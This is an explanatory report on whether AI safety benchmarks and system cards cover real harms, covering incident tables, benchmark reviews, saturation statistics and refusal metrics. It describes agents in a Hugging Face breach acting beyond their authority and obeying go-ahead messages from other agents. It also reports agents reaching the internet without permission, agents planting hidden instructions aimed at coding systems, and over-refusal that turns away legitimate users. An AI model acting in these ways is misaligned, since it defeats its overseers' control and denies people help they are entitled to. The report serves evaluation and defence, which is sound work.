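| AI-run network intrusion | Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Few known cases; severe | CVE-Bench, cyber range, expert-level cyber tasks | The ability, yes; its use by attackers, no |
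| Agents outside their authorised scope | Hugging Face breach and UK AISI's tests, July 2026 | Dozens of known incidents; potentially severe | Astra's alignment suite; outside testers' simulations | Partly; results differ by setting |
| Fraud and persuasion | Developers' reports of phishing and research on victims | Probably common; losses vary | Fraud requests to agents; simulated scams | Fraud, partly; persuasion, often not |
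| Self-harm in long conversations | Lawsuit over a teenager's death, August 2025 | Small share of conversations, many users; can be fatal | Usage-policy tests that include long conversations | Only if the danger emerges gradually |
| Help with biological weapons | Test results, not incidents | No reliable count; catastrophic | Virology questions; expert planning exercises | Planning, partly; hands-on laboratory work, no |
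| Harmful instructions hidden in content an agent reads | Instructions planted during UK AISI's tests, July 2026 | Frequency unknown; depends on the agent's access | Prompt-injection tests | In tool results, yes; from other agents, unclear |

The intrusion entry refers to a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that the company judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage operation against about 30 organisations. Hacking benchmarks measure the relevant ability and would have shown it growing.

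OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked, as an agent, to help commit fraud. That is a useful behaviour test, but a real fraudster may not reveal the purpose of a request. In cybersecurity, Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that three leading models of 2024 complied with 8% to 34% of openly malicious requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The same models complied with 90% to 99% of the more realistic requests that the researchers wrote in neutral language. Some of those requests were innocent on their face, so refusing them all would have been wrong. Still, a high refusal rate on blatant requests gives little assurance about disguised ones. The scam tests that Mai and colleagues developed with law enforcement, described earlier, resemble real fraud more closely. Persuasion is a separate gap, as the GPT-5.5 card showed.

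The self-harm entry refers to the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 and blamed months of conversations with ChatGPT. A test of single, explicit statements of suicidal intent would miss a conversation in which the danger becomes clear only over time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a small benchmark for American adolescents that comes closer to covering such conversations. It includes direct and indirect disclosures, role-play and longer exchanges. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, 12.5% of responses from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the "Good" standard, as did 9.7% of those from Gemini 3.6 Flash.

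These figures don't measure how many people came to harm. An AI model graded the responses, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of just 30. But the benchmark shows that a developer could test for this harm, so a reader can reasonably ask why a card includes no similar test.

Biological weapons are on the list because of their severity. The *International AI Safety Report* found that several companies in 2025 could no longer rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A single incident could be disastrous, so this risk needs a test even if the incident databases contain no cases.

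The last entry involves agents as both senders and recipients of instructions. During UK AISI's tests, according to Scientific American, some agents planted hidden instructions intended to manipulate AI coding systems. In the Hugging Face incident, agents acted on messages from other agents that had no authority over them. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the planned attack was unauthorised, and stopped. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead message with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI reports that Astra is much more robust to prompt injection than Sol. A reader should check whether the attacks in that test include messages from other agents, or only text in web pages and documents.

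### What the published benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues built the adolescent benchmark to illustrate a wider review. They coded 210 AI safety benchmarks by hand for which risks each one detects, how it quantifies them, and how well its scores connect to real-world harm. For the first of these, they used the Rumsfeld matrix from risk management, which sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

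| Class | What it means here | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Established risks with preset triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but don't fully understand, such as new ways round a safeguard | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Failures well documented in other research but rarely treated as safety problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data | 5 |
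| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state their blind spots, and 143 rely on single-turn interactions, which a later section covers. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. In most cases, then, a reader has to fill in the severity column independently.

Yu and colleagues caution that their counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements. Sorting benchmarks into classes takes judgement, but even if the researchers had wrongly put 20 in the first class, it would still hold 150 of the 210. A more serious limitation for readers of system cards is that the review covers only published benchmarks. Developers also use private tests, which may be better or worse at finding new problems.

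A second review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), catalogues 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It sorts them by the risks each mainly tests, and some count under more than one risk.

| Risk | Benchmarks that mainly test it |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Tampering with an agent's memory or stored data | 7 |
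| Escape from human control | 6 |
| Leaks of private data | 6 |
| Hidden instructions | 5 |
| Unsafe use of tools | 5 |
| Harmful tasks at a user's request | 4 |
| Pursuit of a goal at the expense of rules or ethics | 4 |
| Damage to the surroundings | 3 |
| Inconsistent or error-prone behaviour | 0 |

Interaction between agents has the most benchmarks, with nine, but that count doesn't show that it is the best-tested risk or that the Hugging Face incident should have been expected. All nine run in artificial test environments and give agents only a limited set of tools. Six don't check whether the agents still do useful work, which is also a weakness of refusal rates. None tests how one agent's error spreads through a chain of others. One of the nine, SafeAgents, mostly reruns four existing benchmarks with different arrangements of agents.

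The nine benchmarks also differ from the July incident. As Li and colleagues describe them, they put several agents together from the start and then test for collusion, leaks or the influence of a compromised member. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and weren't supposed to communicate. A suite could include all nine benchmarks and still not test whether isolated agents will find a way to work together.

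Other rows have the same problem. The three benchmarks on damage to the surroundings concern household robots, so they don't test whether an agent would damage a company's computer systems. Nearly all the memory benchmarks involve an attacker who plants false information. None covers cases where an agent's working memory fills up and a routine summary drops the instruction to ask before acting. Li and colleagues cite real incidents of this kind. They also found that nobody had validated the benchmarks' results against incidents in actual use.

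A good score on one safety benchmark also can't replace a score on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks and found little agreement between the rankings, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Grok 4.20 was the worst model at refusing harmful tasks but the best at resisting hidden instructions on the AgentDojo benchmark. The study is small, and ten of the twelve models had identical scores on one of the benchmarks, which limits what any ranking could show. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a model that does well on one kind of agent risk will do well on the rest.

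Tests of the same harm can give conflicting results. In the same study, every hidden-instruction attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded in AgentDojo, but none did in InjecAgent, another benchmark for the same risk. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, the model had been almost fully resistant. The AgentDojo result may partly reflect the test set-up, although Li and colleagues attribute it to genuine vulnerability. It therefore helps to note which attack a test uses before marking a harm as covered.

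### Why hacking scores alone don't measure cyber risk

The table lists hacking benchmarks as measuring an ability but not its use by attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue this point in detail. Engineers who assess a risk first identify the hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A capability benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works reliably. It provides almost none of the other information needed to estimate frequency or severity.

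Attackers are also more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them target many victims at once, requires less expertise than older methods, or gets past existing defences. The damage then depends on who the attackers are, what they want, whether the method is new to defenders, and whether it enables people who could not have attacked before.

The FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, even though language models write convincing emails cheaply. A test of persuasive writing would have suggested a growing danger. Another organisation's count dropped suddenly that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email is probably not what limits these operations. Some scammers may even prefer unconvincing messages because the people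 who answer them are the easiest to defraud, in which case a test of fluent writing measures the wrong skill.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied their method to their own benchmark of 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask an assistant during an operation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 33% to 55% of them correctly and rarely refused. The researchers still judged the risk to be moderate, because the answers mainly sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill.

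Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the argument that capabilities should be tested broadly because nobody can reliably predict which ones attackers will take up, and a change in circumstances can suddenly make an impractical one useful. On this view, capability scores serve as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that risk frameworks are incomplete but reply that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. Both positions seem right. A sharp rise in a hacking score is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is.

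Their main point has held up better than their evidence of low adoption, which predates both the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face breach. Their framework also assumes that an attacker chooses to use the model, which nobody did at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* now treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe cyber harm. Costs and expertise matter for the first, but to assess the second, a reader needs to know how likely the model is to stray from its task, what systems it can reach, and whether anyone is monitoring it.

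Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges in the security company's FrontierCyber benchmark. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. Astra's successful runs were also substantially cheaper, assuming the same price per token. The cost comparison is especially useful because it bears on whether attackers would adopt the model, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend reporting such figures. The challenge scores don't measure who will have access to the model or how much faster defenders will find and fix the same weaknesses.

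To interpret a high or low cyber score in a model card, a reader needs to know which attackers the developer has in mind and what those attackers could already do with existing tools. A good explanation compares the model with those tools, states how much time or money it saves attackers, and cites threat reports on what attackers are doing, rather than judging risk from the share of challenges solved alone.

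### Failures that nobody has thought of

Comparing tests with known incidents is limited because the next serious failure may not be on anyone's list. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, is by one of the investigators of the July incident. If someone who studies these failures professionally did not expect it, it seems unreasonable to demand that a developer should have had a benchmark for it. On this view, an empty row shows only that the developer could not have predicted the incident.

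That is a fair defence of a missing fixed test, but a less convincing defence of the whole suite, because there were warning signs before the July failure. As early as late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in the evaluations where the incident happened. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight. Still, people could have caught the preparations for the attack on Hugging Face by watching what the agents were doing and acting on it, without having predicted such an attack.

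This supports Yu and colleagues' case for open-ended search, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of scoring answers to preset questions. They suggest varying prompts automatically, using language models to write new tests, and letting groups of agents interact. The two benchmarks in their last class show that this can work. Research of this kind has unexpectedly found herd behaviour among agents and tasks at which larger models do worse. OpenAI's automated auditors, mentioned earlier, use a similar approach.

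Searching for new failures has limits too. Testers can miss a failure that takes weeks to develop, or one that neither they nor their monitors recognise as a failure. It helps if developers state what their benchmark doesn't cover, although this doesn't reveal new failures. If they state that a jailbreak benchmark excludes manipulation over several turns, readers know to leave the row for it empty. Otherwise, readers may assume that a good score covers such manipulation.

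A card that covers unknown failures well describes who searched, for how long, with what access, what they found and which findings led to new tests. It also lists the harms that the developer did not test for. If a card says only "We conducted extensive red-teaming", with no findings or exclusions, the reader has almost nothing to check. New tests built in response to an incident also need scrutiny. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the one at Hugging Face. Its new measure of infrastructure attacks should catch a repeat during hacking tasks, but it may not detect an agent that exceeds its authority while handling a company's payments.

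## Checking whether a benchmark can still show a difference

Even a benchmark that tests for the right harm can be saturated, meaning that recent models all score so close to the limit that it no longer distinguishes between them. For each test in the inventory, a reader should check how far scores are from the limit and whether the test has enough items to show a change.

### What a score near the limit means

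Developers often use capability tests for a rule-out, which is the argument that a model is below a danger threshold because it fails a test that a dangerous model would pass. Once a model passes, developers can no longer use that test to rule out danger from it or from any more capable model. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, though, because most of these tests are easier than the real task.

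A perfect score on a refusal test is good news, since the model handles the requests in that test. But it leaves no failures to study, so it doesn't show which harmful requests still get through, and the next model can't score higher.

A capability test can also stop being useful for ruling out a capability while its scores still have room to rise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a set of programming tasks that Anthropic had used to argue that its models could not yet replace an entry-level AI researcher. One task is to speed up the training of a small language model. An expert's solution made training 4 times faster, and Opus 4.6 made it 34 times faster. A speed-up has no obvious upper limit, so the task could probably still separate Opus 4.6 from a better model, but it can no longer help rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher. Anthropic called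 the tasks saturated or nearly saturated, discontinued them, and relied mainly on a staff survey and qualitative impressions instead.

Developers call a benchmark "saturated" when it no longer distinguishes between models, but also when a model has reached the score that would indicate danger. It helps to check for these two problems separately.

### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks and examined 14 properties that might be related to it. Many of the benchmarks came from the reports that large developers publish with their models. The researchers call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed, and stagnant if the scores are indistinguishable but could still improve a lot.

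Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. It first estimates how much the gap between the two could vary by chance (its standard error):

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

Here m is the square root of the number of test items. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap divided by SE. It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE, and the researchers count 0.7 or above as high. For example, if a benchmark has 400 items and the two scores are 95% and 92%, SE is 7.8 percentage points and the index is 0.86.

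By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The share was 42.9% among those released in the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. Age alone did not have a statistically significant effect, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because more items reduce the standard error used in the formula.

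Benchmarks curated by experts remained better able to show differences between models than others of a similar age. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help. It is still a good reason not to assume that a private benchmark can show differences between current models.

The "nearly half" figure depends on the formula counting only the square root of the number of items, which makes scores look much noisier than they normally would. If all 400 items in the example counted, SE would be 1.7 points and the index would drop from 0.86 to 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues counted all items in their data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking changed little. The index also uses the best observed score as the limit, so it can rate a very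 hard test as saturated if all the leading models do equally badly.

Most of these benchmarks measure general abilities, not safety, so we can't tell from the study how many of the tests in a system card are saturated. But a reader can make a similar comparison by checking whether the gap between recent models' scores is larger than the margin of error.

### Why Anthropic called a score of 66% saturated

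Anthropic stated in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations. It reported scores of about 100% on Cybench with 30 tries per task (pass@30) and 66% on CyberGym with one try.

Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, has little room left to show improvement. Anthropic ran 37 of the puzzles. With one try per puzzle, Opus 4.6 solved 93% on average, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. A better model could score at most 7 points higher than Opus 4.6 with one try, and no higher with 30 tries, because Opus 4.6 already solved every puzzle that way.

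CyberGym, by contrast, still shows clear differences between models. In each of its 1,507 tasks, a model receives a description of a known weakness in open-source software and has to reproduce it. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, Opus 4.5 scored 51.0% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 29.8%. The gap between the two Opus models is 15.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, counting every task. Opus 4.6 still left a third of the tasks unsolved.

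Anthropic gives no reason next to the figure, but several are possible. Some of the remaining tasks may be faulty, in which case the real limit is below 100%. The score also comes from one try with extended thinking switched off, so the model could probably do better with more tries or extended thinking. Most likely, Anthropic no longer found the score reassuring. Its staff had seen abilities in internal testing that the benchmarks didn't capture, including some they had expected only in later models. That is a good reason to build harder tests, but it isn't saturation in the usual sense. Anthropic also concluded that its benchmarks could no longer track progress, which seems too pessimistic about CyberGym.

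The word "all" is questionable too. Anthropic breaks down its results on hacking challenges, including those from Cybench, by category. With 30 tries at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49 across the five categories, and 5 of the 7 that involve attacking software on a remote server. The counts need care, though, because Anthropic describes 15 web challenges but reports results for 13.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has sections on four cyber tests. ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and a test of attacks on the Firefox browser were not in the February card. CyberGym was in both, so Anthropic evidently still found it useful. Cybench no longer has its own section.

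In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and tries to turn one into a working attack. It gets half credit for gaining control of a processor register, a step towards a full attack. Anthropic ran the test 250 times per model with safeguards off.

| Model | Full attack | At least half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 35.2% |
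| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 86.8% |

This test separates models that differ greatly in ability, partly because it gives half credit. Opus 4.7 completed a full attack in 3 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in none, a difference that could easily be chance. With half credit included, the totals are 88 and 22, a difference that chance would not easily explain. A test can therefore be too hard to show a difference, as well as too easy.

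The Firefox test may soon stop showing differences between models, given Mythos Preview's score. OSS-Fuzz leaves more room for improvement. In this test, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in 228 open-source projects, starting from about 830 places in the code and without clues about the weakness. Mythos Preview achieved the top grade on 12 targets and Opus 4.8 on none.

### Reports that hacking tests had fallen behind

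The UK's AI Security Institute had the same problem with its cyber tests. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks. Those tasks take an expert up to 12 hours, which ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports is too short to show where the models become unreliable.

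The institute had to limit each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to calculate a time horizon, because the success rates would otherwise have been too high. A fixed limit is a sensible way to keep scores comparable, but it makes the time horizon a lower bound. On the expert-level tasks in the GPT-5.5 card, the institute allowed 20 times as many tokens.

By July 2026, this had become an industry-wide complaint. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin had concluded that these benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) repeated the story a day later, citing Axios, so the two articles count as one source.

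Slater's claim is better evidence of what a skilled team can get out of a model than of what the benchmarks can measure in an ordinary test. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, and its agents had additional training and help from human experts. A standard model, Opus 4.5, scored 51.0% on CyberGym at about the time Armadin gave up on public benchmarks. For a safety claim, though, what a skilled team can achieve may be more relevant.

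### How OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their refusal tests

OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks, reported in the GPT-5.5 card, because its earlier Standard evaluations of harmful requests had become relatively saturated. OpenAI based the new ones on difficult conversations from real use in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, so the scores are low by design. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe answers on 82.2% of the harassment items, but this doesn't mean it fails in 18% of ordinary conversations about harassment.

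Choosing items this way may also favour newer models, because the items target the weaknesses of older models and a new model may have different ones. Some of a new model's apparent improvement could come from this difference, so a good developer keeps adding cases that the latest model fails.

Even these benchmarks leave little room for improvement in some categories. On nonviolent illicit behaviour, the four models in the card scored between 99.0% and 100%. A reader should check each category, because an average can hide the ones where scores can barely rise. But a category at its limit can still show a decline. GPT-5.5's extremism score, for example, dropped after three consecutive models had scored 100%. If OpenAI had removed the category as saturated, readers of the card would not have seen the drop.

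Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test, which was based on StrongReject, a public set of harmful questions. In the new test, the attacker probes the model, adapts to its answers and escalates. OpenAI developed the test from exercises in which testers had tried to break its safeguards. It measures how well the model does in the worst case, which leaves more room to show a difference than an average over many weak attacks.

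Harder tests can saturate quickly too. Anthropic added harder refusal tests to the Opus 4.6 card because its older ones were nearing saturation. It dropped the harder tests less than four months later, in the Opus 4.8 card, because recent models were already scoring at or near the limit. Anthropic had made the harder prompts by automatically altering existing ones, and has now gone back to its smaller standard sets, which its policy experts keep updating. This fits the finding about expert curation, though it is only one case.

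### How many prompts it takes to show a difference

A perfect score on a refusal test limits how often the model can be failing, but the limit may be higher than it seems. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

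p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 300 prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a service that received a million similar requests would give 10,000 harmful answers. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a developer needs 3,000 prompts without a failure, and for 0.01% it needs 30,000.

Comparing two very safe models takes even more. Anthropic reported a harmless-response rate of 99.78% for Claude Opus 4.5 on clearly harmful requests, which is a failure rate of 0.22%. Suppose a later model fails only 0.10% of the time. The number of prompts needed for each model is roughly:

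n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two failure rates are p₁ and p₂. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the developer accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level). The value of z₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of finding a difference that does exist (the power). This gives:

n = 7.85 × 0.003194 / 0.00000144 ≈ 17,400

With only 300 prompts, the model that fails 0.22% of the time would get a perfect score in about 52% of tests, and the safer model would get one in about 74%. Both would often score 100%, even though one fails more than twice as often as the other.

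Harder tests can reveal a difference between models with fewer prompts. By the same formula, telling a 10% failure rate from a 5% one takes about 430 prompts per model. That is about a fortieth of the number in the example above, even though the ratio between the rates is similar, because the harder test produces many more failures to compare.

If a card gives a margin of error but not the number of items, a reader can sometimes estimate the number from the margin. Anthropic reports a harmless-response rate of 97.98% for Opus 4.8, with a margin of 0.11 percentage points. If the margin is one standard error, the score is based on about 16,000 independent responses. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the number is about 63,000. Opus 4.7 scored 97.43% with a similar margin, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

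These calculations assume that every response is independent. Ten answers to the same prompt, or one prompt translated into seven languages, provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. But developers usually give both models the same prompts, and comparing the answers prompt by prompt can sometimes detect the same difference with fewer prompts.

Graders also make mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in 500 as harmful, those mistakes alone produce a failure rate of 0.2%, which is nearly all of Opus 4.5's 0.22%. When failures are this rare, people need to read the flagged answers before comparing scores.

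Small samples cause the same problem in capability tests. Help Net Security reports that in one of the UK institute's simulations, a 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. Both models can complete the attack, but these results don't establish which is better at it.

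### Contamination and faulty items

A high score may also come from contamination, which means test items or their answers were in the model's training data. Developers can search the training data for copies of the items. Outsiders usually can't, but they can check whether a model does worse on reworded questions or on questions written after its training data ends. They can also give the model the beginning of an item and see whether it reproduces the rest.

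The easiest check is to compare the benchmark's release date with the cutoff date of the model's training data. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics contest, and adds that contamination may have inflated the score. The contest took place in February 2025 and the model's training data includes web pages up to May 2025, so the questions and answers were online in time for the model to learn them.

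Models with web access can also find answers during a test. After publishing the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic found 11 more cases of this in one version of BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Readers can be confident that the effect was small here only because Anthropic looked for leaks and published the correction.

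Answers to cyber benchmarks are especially likely to end up in training data, because security researchers publish accounts of the weaknesses they find. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, who suspects that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. The same score could also mean that the models are good at the tasks, so a developer should report how it checked for training on the benchmark.

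Faulty items can raise or lower scores. The best-known example from 2026 is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks that uses automated tests to check the model's solutions. R&D World reports that OpenAI retired the benchmark after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. Akhtar and colleagues write that many of the tasks models often fail have tests that are too narrow or too wide and reject working solutions. High scores increasingly reflected how much of the underlying code a model had seen in training.

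The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which models often failed to solve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. About 82 of these were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. Starting with the problems that strong models fail is an efficient way to find faults, but it doesn't show how many of the problems they pass are also faulty.

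These faults matter for safety claims because Anthropic used 45 of the harder SWE-bench problems to test for dangerous autonomy. The threshold was an average of more than 22.5 problems solved, and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24. If the tests had wrongly rejected correct solutions to two problems, the model could have been over the threshold. Anthropic describes the 45 as valid tasks, so it may have removed some bad ones, and it was applying strict precautions to the model anyway. Still, a result this close to the threshold can't be used to rule out dangerous autonomy until someone has checked whether the rejected solutions were actually wrong.

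Whether an error makes a model look safer or more dangerous depends on the kind of test. Contamination overstates the danger in a capability test, because it makes the model look more capable, but it overstates safety in a refusal test, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular prompts. Items that mark correct solutions wrong make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

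Faulty items can also make a model look less safe. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on the hate category of the Production Benchmarks, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It left the score in the table with a note, which is better than silently removing the items. Corrected scores for all four models would have been more useful, because readers still can't tell whether GPT-5.5 is better or worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in this category.

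### Replacing a test without losing the comparison

Replacing a test interrupts the record of scores, but developers can reduce the gap by running older models on the new test. OpenAI did this with the Production Benchmarks, and the card shows results for three earlier models next to those for GPT-5.5.

Earlier models should also be rescored when the grader changes. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced the model that grades its refusal tests with a newer one that catches more moderate violations. It then graded Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 in the same way, but the card's table does not include Opus 4.5. The old score for Opus 4.5 was 99.78%, compared with 97.98% for Opus 4.8, which is a ninefold difference in failure rate. Much or all of that difference could come from the stricter grader and updated prompts.

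Rerunning older models doesn't always allow a fair comparison. They may have changed since launch or no longer be available, and the tools and prompts may suit the new model better. Outside testers also have little time for reruns. Axios reports that some now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that they often share a single connection with capped usage. A reasonable minimum is for the developer to run both the old and new tests on at least one model, and to publish the old test's last score and the reason for dropping it.

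Good replacements can also be expensive. The testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, based on serious, unpublished weaknesses. Its chief executive told Axios that each such weakness can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, a set as large as Cybench would cost $2 million to $4 million, and it would lose much of its value once the weaknesses became public.

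FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark from the comparison of Astra and Sol, avoids some of this cost by using real systems without planted weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that models get a goal and a starting point but no hints, and receive credit for partial progress. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that should have access only to the browser, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions.

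A challenge built on a real system can become harder after an update, or much easier once someone publishes a weakness in it. Irregular therefore ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot that fixes the software versions, goals and scoring rules. Scores from different snapshots aren't directly comparable, so a card that reports a FrontierCyber result should give the snapshot's date and include an older model's score on the same snapshot.

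## Checking whether the test resembles the way harm happens

A benchmark can cover the right harm and separate good models from bad ones, yet still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score reflects what the benchmark's makers want to measure. To judge it, a reader has to compare the test with the way the harm happens, including who is involved, how long it takes, and what the model can do besides write text. Benchmarks outside safety have this problem too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a review that examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and recommended eight ways to make such benchmarks more valid.

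### What a refusal rate leaves out

A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals. It also turns away people who are thinking of ending their lives, and parents who want to know how to talk to a child at risk. Anthropic's November 2026 post on safety evaluations treats this as a failure. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". A good reply would offer support and direct the person to human help, but a refusal rate can't distinguish that reply from a harmful one, because neither is a refusal.

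Anthropic proposes asking whether the model did the right thing with a given input. This covers innocent requests that could still lead to harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The person may have to guess the dose if the model refuses, or may be poisoned if it answers carelessly. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details that would enable harm.

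A model can therefore fail through harmful compliance, when it gives an answer that helps someone do harm, or through over-refusal, when it turns down a request it should have met. Developers need to report both, because a model can reduce one simply by increasing the other. Take two imaginary models that each receive 100,000 requests on a sensitive subject, 1,000 of them harmful:

| | Model A | Model B |
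|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 97% |
| Harmless requests refused | 30% | 1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless requests turned away | 29,700 | 990 |

Model A looks safer on the first row alone, but whether it is the better model depends on the subject. If the harmful answers would help someone build a biological weapon, giving 20 fewer could justify a great many needless refusals. If the subject is self-harm, Model A is probably the worse model, because it would turn away nearly 29,000 more people with legitimate questions, some of them in distress.

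Anthropic's reporting on suicide and self-harm is an example of a better format. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic divides its single-message tests into requests with clear risk, harmless requests and ambiguous ones, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the requests with clear risk, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also reports refusals alongside these figures. Because the tests measure whether a response is appropriate, a flat refusal doesn't automatically count as a success. However, the messages are synthetic, and the model sees each one without any earlier conversation.

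Over-refusal can also distort tests of accuracy. In August 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of its own models with Anthropic's Claude models. In tests of hallucination (stating false information as fact), the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. That kept them from making many false statements, but their accuracy on the questions they did answer was low. A developer could present the same result as a strength by reporting only the number of false statements.

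Researchers found in 2026 that the prompts in safety datasets rely on obvious warning words. A reader can look for a sample prompt in the card and judge whether someone who wanted the harmful answer would write it that way.

### Harms that develop over many messages

A single message may reveal little, as romance scams show. Help Net Security's *LLMs are automating the human part of romance scams* (2025) describes a study based on interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations. About 87% of the workers spent their time on repetitive text conversations, mostly to make contact and build a relationship. More senior staff then took over to ask for money.

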